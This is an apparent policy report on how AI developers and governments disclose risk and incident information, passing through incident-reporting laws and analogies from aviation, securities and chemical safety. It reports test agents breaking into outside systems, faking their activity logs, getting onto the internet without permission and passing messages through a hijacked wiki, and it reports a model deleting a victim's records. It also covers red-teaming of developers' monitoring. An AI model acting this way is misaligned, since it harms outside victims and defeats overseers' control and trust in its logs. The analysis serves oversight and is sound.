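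Developers have sometimes allowed disclosure even where the security argument is strongest. In March 2026, METR published an account of how one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar account of OpenAI's monitoring, produced with the research organisation Redwood Research. Bot Mutiny reports that the weaknesses were in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting live systems, though METR has not verified the repairs.

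Developers have mostly given commercial reasons for the redactions METR has described. Anthropic cited intellectual property for four of the five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report, and the danger of helping other developers for the much larger cuts in November. It gave these reasons openly and did not disguise commercial secrets as security secrets in those two documents. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a commercial reason justifies withholding evidence about a serious risk from the public, and from a committee that has offered to keep it confidential.

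## When should an AI incident be reported in confidence, and when in public?

A company can take months over a risk report, but after an incident other people may need the facts within days. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Both companies published accounts of what happened, although California's incident-reporting law did not require either to tell the state.

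Confidential reporting should produce more reports, and franker ones, because a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to describe an incident vaguely or not look for one. It also protects victims, since other attackers could use an account of how an intruder got in until the weakness is fixed. Public reporting warns other organisations with the same weakness and lets customers, legislators and courts judge the developer. Victims may also prefer it, as Hugging Face's chief executive did in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

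The benefits of confidential reporting and of public reporting mostly concern different facts. The method of a break-in can help an attacker, but its date, the kind of system involved and whether the danger is over rarely will.

### What the laws require

California's law requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's archive, the report need only contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also invites members of the public to report incidents in confidence.

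| Rules | Usual deadline | Faster deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Same as California | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
| Illinois | Same as New York | Same as California | Anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 |
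| EU Code of Practice | Up to 15 days, depending on severity | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Updates every four weeks and a final report |

In the three states, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the ordinary report goes to the state's Attorney General as well as its emergency agency.

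All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, with no expiry date. In New York, a report stays exempt after the state office passes it to another government body, according to the State Senate's text. California's law lets officials pass a report to other parts of government, but it does not mention sharing it with other developers who might have the same problem. It also does not require the developer to tell the victim, though data-breach laws sometimes do.

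The yearly summaries may contain little detail. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise the interests protected by the redaction clauses. They must also anonymise the incidents, but these occur at only a handful of companies, so a reader who follows the news could often guess which company was involved. A cautious official would therefore remove details of the incident as well as the company's name.

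The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice turns that into deadlines, including the two- and five-day limits described by the law firm BCLP. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the Code requires in a report: the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties, the model's part in the incident, the root cause and the corrective measures. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. These reports give officials far more information than California's short statement, but officials receive them under the Act's confidentiality duties.

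### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

Reporting deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which has four categories. Three of them require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if someone is hurt as a result. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

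Soon after the break-in, Arnold and Llerena concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that it arguably fell outside all four categories. They thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, and noted that nobody outside OpenAI could yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

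Later that month, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is evidence of deception that Snow may not have had. It illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that officials may need the report to find out whether the developer had to send one. It does not settle whether the break-in demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose a failure of safeguards. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

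A lower threshold would produce more reports of events that hurt nobody. Legislators would then have to decide which of these reports the public should see, a question other industries have been answering for decades.

### Aviation: confidential near misses, public accidents

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

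Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read them, sometimes call the reporter to learn more, and then remove identifying details. They alert people who can fix urgent hazards, and put many of the anonymised reports in a public database. To encourage reporting, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record.

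People trust NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System enough to have sent it more than two million reports, and NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. Nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard is also a poor guide to how common it is.

Confidential reporting in aviation conceals who nearly caused an accident, but it does not cover crimes or accidents that happened. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Anyone who cites aviation as a model for confidential AI reporting should mention both the confidential reports and the public findings.

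Anonymity would be harder in AI. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but a description of an unusual AI test might reveal which of five companies ran it. The promise of leniency is also weaker. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but the reports still go to the body that can fine the company. A neutral recipient might work best for individual engineers who see something alarming in a test and do not know whether their employer will act on it.

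### Software flaws: a private warning and a deadline

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker privately and agree on or announce a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, sometimes after a short grace period. Makers get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

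Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, and that only one fix missed the deadline that year. Makers may have sped up for other reasons, but knowing the publication date gives them a strong reason to finish before it. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after reporting each flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details.

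Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. They must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

The deadline works because the finder, not the maker, controls it. In an AI incident, the developer is often both the party at fault and the only one who knows about it. One exception is Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion into its own systems and published first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts another, in which the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. When no outside party finds the incident, a regulator would have to set the deadline.

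### Securities law: an official decides on the delay

A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company can omit technical details that would hamper its response. It can delay disclosure only if the US Attorney General tells the Commission in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30, then by a final 60 in extraordinary national-security cases. Any further delay requires an order from the Commission.

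AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in disclosure in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July. The delay had a real drawback, because customers spent almost three months unaware that strangers had a record of whom they had called. But it was temporary, and an official with no stake in AT&T's reputation had judged it necessary.

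The rule exists for investors, so it fits many AI incidents poorly. It does not cover companies without listed securities, and a break-in can seriously harm an outside organisation while costing a very large developer too little to matter to its shareholders.

### The 2026 break-ins

| Step | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Three Claude incidents | Fourth Claude incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | April onwards | January |
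| Discovery | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 24 July | August |
| Notice to victims | 20 July | 27 July, with one victim still not reached on 30 July | By 9 September |
| Notice to government | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | Not required in California | Not required in California |
| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 30 July | 9 September |

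In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an attack on its systems, but the company did not know whose agent it was. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had collected credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. The one-day delay is easy to defend because OpenAI was shutting down the tests and removing accounts that the agents had created.

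OpenAI's handling of the earlier warning signs is harder to excuse. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that in late May an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

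OpenAI was right to tell JFrog privately, because an attacker could have used the same flaw against other companies that use Artifactory. But OpenAI could also have warned other developers that agents in hacking tests were trying to escape through package servers, which would have helped attackers very little. OpenAI seems to have missed the significance of these events more than concealed it, since by its own account the leaders of its incident response did not understand how the agents were communicating. A duty to report near misses would have required OpenAI to write the events down and explain them to an outsider before the tests resumed.

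Details came slowly after 21 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was still investigating. An ongoing investigation is a good reason to wait before explaining the cause, and holding back the agents' techniques protected other Artifactory users while JFrog prepared patches. Neither consideration is a reason to withhold the alert of 27 June, but the earlier warning signs were still news on 26 August, when Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

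Once the repairs were under way, OpenAI published a detailed report with a minute-by-minute list of events. It disclosed that agents had read 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for its own security monitoring. OpenAI withheld the name of one affected service, calling it "Organization 1", but readers lose almost nothing by not knowing it. The lack of independent evidence about OpenAI's own response is a larger gap. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour but agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, as Mission Local reported, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account.

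Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its own test records on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. This is the best evidence from 2026 for disclosing incidents promptly and in public. If OpenAI had told only a state office, in confidence, Anthropic would have had no reason to look, and those two organisations might still not know that a model had taken their credentials.

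Anthropic was unaware of the incidents until 24 July, so the months of silence before then did not protect anyone. It then took three days, including a weekend, to tell the victims. Security is a poor reason for that delay, because the victims needed to change their passwords, though Anthropic may have needed the time to identify them. It waited three more days before publishing, which gave the victims time to start repairs. Anthropic also left out their names and withheld most of the transcripts, which protected the organisation it had not yet reached.

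Anthropic's July account was less accurate because it was published quickly. In it, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour by its models. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. It also reported that one model had deleted a victim's records, and disclosed the fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It said a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

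These corrections do not show that Anthropic should have waited until September. The victims and other developers needed to know in July what had happened, and could learn why later. But a reporting law should require corrections, as the EU's Code does through updates every four weeks, whereas California lets the developer decide whether to make them.

A test case for confidential reporting began in May, when OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The public did not find out until Reuters reported it. The European Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The filing date would be useless to an attacker, but without it the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the takeover promptly or only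 once journalists were asking about it.

### Delay with an end date

When secrecy has no end date, somebody has to argue for publication, and the people most likely to do so don't know there is anything to publish. If there is an end date, the company has to argue for more time. California, New York and Illinois have chosen open-ended secrecy for incident reports. Anthropic did the same with the incident it redacted entirely from its August risk report.

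A better rule would set different dates for different facts. The developer would tell victims and the regulator at once. Within about two weeks, it would publish a short notice giving the date of the incident, the kind of system affected, whether the danger continued and when more information would follow. It would publish the technical account once a fix was available, and within 90 days unless an official outside the company granted a written extension. Near misses could stay confidential, as in aviation, with a neutral body sending anonymised warnings to other developers.

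OpenAI's handling of Hugging Face after 20 July and Anthropic's handling of its four incidents would both roughly have met that timetable, so the rule would require little of companies that already disclose. It would have made a difference to the German wiki, and to any developer that decides to say nothing.

Some flaws take longer than 90 days to repair, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, which require users to move to new algorithms. Extensions are therefore necessary, but granting them routinely will bring back open-ended secrecy. The securities rule limits this by capping the total delay. A regulator could also publish the number of extensions in force and the age of the oldest one.

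A company that must publish whatever it finds may also search less carefully. Anthropic read 141,006 test runs voluntarily, and heavy penalties for what it found would discourage other developers from doing the same. Aviation addresses this problem by reducing penalties for people who promptly report their own mistakes, without keeping accidents secret. In New York, the reporting period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by declining to reach a conclusion, but it does not address developers that never read their logs.

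## Can governments protect what companies give them?

According to one argument, even confidential reports to a regulator can reduce security, because the regulator may fail to keep them secret even if every official is honest. When a developer tells a government office how a model got past its monitor, it creates a second copy of that account on computers it does not control. If every developer does this, the office will hold sensitive files from the whole industry, and a thief who breaks in once can take them all.

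### How much risk does a second copy add?

Let p be the chance that a thief steals a file from the company in a given year, and q the chance that a thief steals the regulator's copy. If the two thefts are independent, the chance that someone steals the file rises from p to

p + q(1 − p)

If the risk is 10 per cent at the company and 5 per cent at the regulator (both figures are invented), sharing the information raises the total risk from 10 to 14.5 per cent.

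Keeping several companies' files in one place makes it more likely that all of them will be stolen together. If five developers each face an independent 10 per cent annual risk of theft, thieves would steal all five files in the same year about once in 100,000 years. If a regulator keeps copies of all five in one place, the chance is about 5 per cent a year. A thief who has all five can also compare them to see which developer has the weakest defences. The regulator's risk may also rise as the collection grows, because a more valuable collection attracts more capable thieves.

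The formula does not account for what is in the file. Losing a monitor's test results is much less serious than losing the model weights. The formula also keeps p fixed, although a regulator that spots a weakness can make the company repair it. If the repair cut the company's own risk from 10 to 4 per cent, the total would be 8.8 per cent, lower than before the company disclosed anything.

### Who has made the argument about AI?

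In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of powerful models report to it every quarter. The reports would have covered training plans, the protection of model weights and safety test results. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had argued earlier that year that such reporting would make new risks more visible and help developers manage them. The bureau's proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

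SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, came close to making the single-target argument in its reply. It cited "recent breaches affecting government-held information" but did not name any. It asked the bureau to collect less, keep the data in an isolated system and clarify whether the reports would be exempt from public-records requests. It also warned against sending an encrypted attachment in one email and the password in another, because an intruder who can read the inbox gets both.

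SIIA wanted the bureau to collect reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, mainly because of the cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for yearly reports for the same reason. It also asked for secure storage and a public-records exemption because the reports would be highly sensitive. In California the following year, a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce went further and cited the risk of theft as a reason to oppose confidential summaries.

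MIRI (2024), a research non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, agreed that leaks would be a large security liability for data centres, but wanted the government to collect much more information, including the locations of computing clusters, the vetting of employees, recent security incidents and details of staff who had left. Such a collection would be very useful to a thief. MIRI nevertheless wrote that sensitivity "should not be used as a reason to allow insufficient reporting or oversight".

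The rule never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. State laws have since created several smaller stores of sensitive information. A large developer covered by the laws of California, New York and Illinois may have to send sensitive reports to offices in all three states, each with its own computers and staff.

### What have intruders taken from government?

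All five breaches below involved sensitive information that people or companies had given to a public body, but none involved an AI developer's files.

| Breach | What intruders reached | How they got in | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2016 | Unpublished company earnings | They bypassed the login controls of EDGAR, the filing system | At least $4.1 million in illegal trading profits, according to the SEC |
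| Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015 | Background-check records on 21.5 million people | A contractor's stolen login | Lasting exposure of US officials to foreign intelligence services |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 2024 | Possibly chemical plants' security assessments and plans | Flaws in a remote-access product | None found, and no evidence of copying |
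| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, 2023–2025 | About 150,000 emails, some on banks' financial condition | An administrator's account | No known losses, but some banks shared less |
| US federal courts, 2025 | Court filings, possibly including sealed ones | Weaknesses in the electronic filing system | Not fully disclosed, though some courts moved sealed filings to paper |

The EDGAR theft is the clearest case of harm to companies and investors. Companies submitted test filings to check that the system would accept their documents, and some included real, unpublished earnings. The thieves passed these earnings figures to traders, who bought or sold shares before the announcements. The SEC did not need real figures in a test, so it could have prevented much of the loss by keeping them out of the system. It discovered the intrusion in 2016 but did not tell the public until September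 2017, after learning that criminals might have traded on the information.

Private firms had not kept such figures safe either. The SEC had already accused the same hacker of breaking into commercial newswires, which receive companies' press releases before publication. It put the illegal profits from that scheme at more than $100 million.

The personnel breach is the best evidence of the risk of keeping sensitive information in one place. A spy could get files on millions of current, former and prospective government workers without approaching them one by one. The harm also lasts, because the victims cannot change their family histories or the 5.6 million stolen fingerprints. Much of the information in an AI safety report goes out of date faster. For example, a description of a monitor is of little use to an attacker once the developer has replaced that monitor.

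The chemical case is embarrassing for CISA, because advising others on computer security is part of its job. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same remote-access product. Its legal authority to enforce its chemical security programme had lapsed six months earlier, yet it was still storing plants' files. But CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruders' reach, which may be why the break-in had no known consequences.

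Intruders read the email of about 100 officials at the Comptroller's office, which supervises national banks, for more than a year before anyone noticed. That supports SIIA's warning about email. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by cutting back on sending the office information electronically. A bank supervisor can compel banks to hand over information, but an AI testing body that relies on voluntary access could lose much more after a similar breach.

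These cases can't be used to estimate q, because the news covers breaches but not years of safe storage. They do show that a government's promise of confidentiality is not enough to protect information, and that how the information is stored affects how much harm a breach does.

### Officials who leak and laws that force release

A regulator with perfect computer security could still lose secrets through its staff. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used confidential information about drug approvals to make more than $3.7 million on the stock market, and went to prison in 2012. Natalie Edwards, a senior official in the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, gave a journalist confidential reports that banks had filed about suspicious transactions, and received a six-month sentence in 2021. The reports helped journalists show that large banks had moved money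 they themselves suspected was criminal.

Carelessness is another risk. Politico reported in January 2026 that CISA's acting director had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025.

Companies may also worry that an official has ties to a competitor. In February 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led, gained access to systems at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau holds confidential information about payment companies, and Musk's company X was preparing its own payment service. The access does not show that X received any of this information. But Musk also owns a frontier developer, so other developers might reasonably ask who in the government could read their files.

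Forced release under public-records law is a smaller risk for AI developers. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal agencies may withhold commercial information that its owner keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private. The 2024 proposal promised confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act, and the state AI laws have their own exemptions from disclosure.

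Most of the remaining risk comes from mistakes. In 2014, someone asked the Department of Homeland Security for records on Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against Google and other companies. The department instead released more than 800 pages about the unrelated Aurora project, which had shown how hackers could destroy a power generator. Another common mistake is blacking out text digitally in a way that readers can sometimes reverse, so the Commerce Department's 2024 notice encouraged companies to submit scans of redacted paper copies.

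### Are the files safer with the developer?

Developers lose secrets too. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, and The New York Times revealed the breach in 2024. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing AI trade secrets from the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents read 956 of its stored secrets.

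A developer's poor security does not fully answer concerns about a regulator's poor security, because the developer keeps its copy after sending one to the regulator, leaving two copies to steal. But if the developer is easy to rob, thieves have less need of the regulator's copy, so that copy adds less risk. A developer with excellent security has a better case for refusing to send its most sensitive files to a poorly protected agency, but it would have to provide evidence about both its own security and the agency's.

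Some agencies have long handled valuable company secrets. The FDA, for example, has received drug makers' manufacturing processes for decades. Drug companies have little choice if they want to sell their products, so their cooperation does not prove that they trust the agency. An agency's clean record is also only moderate evidence that it has kept secrets safe, because intruders can go undetected, as they did at the Comptroller's office. Still, firms have kept investing in new drugs under this system, which would be surprising if regulators could not be trusted with trade secrets at all.

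Most oversight also does not require the information that would do the most damage if stolen. MIRI proposed three levels of confidentiality:

- Algorithmic secrets, the locations of model weights and details of cybersecurity measures would get the highest protection.
- Results and methods of tests would go to particular agencies or trusted partners.
- General information that poses minimal risk if disclosed would need few controls.

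An official checking whether a monitor works would mostly need the test results, and could ask for the underlying method only if the results raised doubts. Developers have a stronger case for withholding material in the top level. If a new training method would let anyone build a dangerous model cheaply, even a small chance of theft could outweigh what a regulator would gain from keeping a copy.

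### Making the target smaller

The surest way for an agency to protect sensitive information is not to hold it. An agency can ask for test results without the test questions, and officials can inspect the most sensitive material at the company's premises without taking a copy. But an agency may not know in advance which details will matter. SIIA wanted the bureau to collect only records closely related to national defence, whereas MIRI's long list would have let officials notice problems they had not thought to ask about. An agency could meet both concerns by routinely collecting little while keeping the right to ask for more.

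A regulator can reduce the risk of holding many companies' secrets in one place by encrypting each developer's files with a different key and storing the keys separately. A thief who steals one key then gets one company's files instead of five. Deletion dates also help, as the chemical programme's leftover files show, but an agency cannot compare new reports with old ones it has deleted.

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) recommended end-to-end encryption for emails, strict access controls and automated defences against phishing. It also recommended that the bureau set rules for sharing companies' information inside and outside the agency. Such rules matter because each agency that receives a copy is another place the information could leak from. New York's law lets its AI office pass developers' summaries to other public bodies, so the security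 of the least careful recipient matters as much as the office's own.

Penalties mainly address leaks by staff. The Defense Production Act provides for up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine for wilfully disclosing confidential information collected under it. A federal employee who reveals trade secrets without authority can also lose their job. These penalties will deter some officials but do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, so they cannot replace secure storage.

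A regulator should also have to tell developers promptly when someone breaks in, so that they can change passwords or replace an exposed safeguard. A developer can reasonably object to sending sensitive files to an agency that refuses to take such steps. Even if the agency takes them, the single-target argument still supports keeping weights and powerful training methods out of its files, but it hardly justifies withholding test results.

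### The UK AI Security Institute and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute lost early access to a frontier model for a reason that had little to do with the institute's ability to keep secrets. The institute tests models before release by voluntary agreement with developers. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, which had never happened before. The model specialises in cybersecurity and life sciences, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations.

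Anthropic's announcement gave no reason specific to the institute. It said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. In June, the government had temporarily restricted exports of the previous version, Mythos 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored access for some US organisations only after the government approved.

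A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment, so the public does not know whether the request was its only reason. Neither the company's announcement nor the official's explanation mentioned any weakness in the institute's security.

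Wanting to secure US systems first is a real security reason, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers, and defenders benefit from using it before it spreads. But this is a better reason to delay access for foreign customers than for a friendly government's testers, who would endanger US systems only if they misused the model or let others get it. If officials feared that, they could have set conditions on how the institute used the model and secured its access. The official's remark about American companies concerns national control, which is a different aim from security.

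The official said the policy was for the US to test every new frontier model first. Yet Jones reported that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Both accounts can be true if US officials had already tested Astra, but it is unclear from the reports whether they had.

Keeping the institute out meant losing the scrutiny of testers who had found and reported an incident during their own tests of Mythos 5. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

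The US soon changed its mind, and developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 12 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was very confident that it would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute's access is voluntary, so it could lose that access again even if it never leaks anything.

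## What happened when chemical plants' worst-case scenarios went into reading rooms?

AI companies give British testers access to their models voluntarily, but Americans have had a legal right since 1990 to find out how badly an accident at a chemical plant could hurt people nearby. In 1999, after the FBI warned that terrorists could use this information, Congress kept the right but made it harder to exercise.

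A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people in 1984. In response, Congress used the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act to require plants that hold large amounts of very dangerous chemicals to send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and to give the public the right to see it. By 2000, about 15,000 plants had sent one.

### How far could the gas travel?

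Each plan includes estimates of the harm a release could do outside the plant. EPA and the Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) explains that the worst-case estimate assumes the largest amount held in any single tank or pipe escapes. For this estimate, the company may count on walls and other barriers that work without power or people, but not on sprinklers or alarms. Each plan also describes a milder and more likely accident.

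Take an invented plant whose largest tank holds 40 tons of a toxic gas. The company assumes that the tank empties in ten minutes, in stable air, which mixes very little, and a light wind of 1.5 metres per second, so the cloud stays concentrated. It then calculates how far the cloud travels before it is too thin to cause serious harm. Suppose the answer is 5 miles. The wind could blow in any direction, so the danger zone is a circle around the plant, and the number of people living in it is

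N = π × r² × d

where r is the distance and d is the number of residents per square mile. With 1,000 residents per square mile, N is about 79,000.

A real cloud would drift one way and reach only some of those people. The estimate also leaves out how likely the accident is. It is mainly useful for comparisons. If the company replaced its 40-ton tank with four 10-ton tanks, the circle would shrink. A neighbour who saw that a similar plant had a smaller circle could ask why this one needed such a big tank.

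EPA was counting on questions like that. According to its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000), the agency had relied partly on publicity to make plants safer, instead of telling each plant which precautions to take.

### The FBI's objection and the 1999 law

EPA designed the plans as electronic forms, and many members of its advisory committee wanted them on the internet. The FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for a target without leaving a trace. They had no commercial reason to hide a plant's hazards, so their objection deserved more trust than the same one from a chemical company.

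EPA agreed to post the plans without the worst-case and milder scenarios. But anyone could still have requested those sections in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them. In 1999, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which blocked such requests for a year. In that time the government had to assess how much posting the scenarios would increase the risk of terrorism and how much making them public would reduce accidents, then write rules based on both.

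The law restricted the document more than the facts in it. Officials could tell the public how far a cloud would travel, but could not hand over the relevant pages of the plan or EPA's database. An official who wilfully broke the rules could be fined up to a total of $1 million a year. Companies could publish their own scenarios, and about 1,000 plants told EPA that they had. Most of the others had to hold one public meeting about their plans.

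### A case for secrecy and a case for openness

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the scenarios would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" for targets. Much of the information was already available but scattered, and a single searchable database would let someone with no technical training compare thousands of plants. The department was especially worried about anonymous access, because criminals avoid asking an official for a document in person.

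Nobody had yet succeeded in causing such a release in the United States, though police had foiled two plots in the previous two years. Some critics thought this was too little evidence of a threat. One pointed out that a terrorist could also use baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities. EPA and the Department of Justice replied that the scenarios also showed the size of the affected area and the types of buildings in it. They added that a plant, unlike a stadium, could itself be used as a weapon.

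EPA's assessment drew on about 1,900 serious accidents that plants covered by the programme reported between mid-1994 and mid-1999. These accidents killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or shelter. EPA expected publicity to make such accidents significantly fewer and less severe.

Its main evidence was the Toxics Release Inventory, a public list of factories' routine emissions. Reported emissions had fallen 43 per cent since 1988, while industrial production had risen 28 per cent. Factories that newspapers had named as the worst polluters had cut their emissions more than others. Critics replied that other regulations and economic pressures could explain the fall. The worst polluters may also have had the easiest cuts to make. EPA's partial answer was that even factories with fairly low emissions cut them more if they had received bad press. This is decent evidence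 that publicity changes how companies behave, but routine emissions are easier to measure and reduce than the chance of a rare accident.

Neither agency put numbers on the trade-off, because they lacked the data. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. The reported accidents killed about 6.6 people a year. If posting the scenarios prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 0.66 lives a year. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, posting would cost more lives than it saved once it raised the yearly chance of an attack by more than

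0.66 / 1,000 = 0.00066

or about 1 in 1,500. Nobody could have said whether the real increase was above or below that figure. The calculation also leaves out injuries, which were far more common than deaths.

The agencies chose caution, arguing that an attack could do much more damage than a typical accident and that terrorists could use the information immediately, while safety improvements would take years. Both points are sensible, but the argument about timing weakens as the years pass, because there would have been time to make the improvements.

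### Notes but no copies

The final rule, which took effect in August 2000, divided the information by how useful it would be to an attacker.

| Information | Justice Department's view | Where the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
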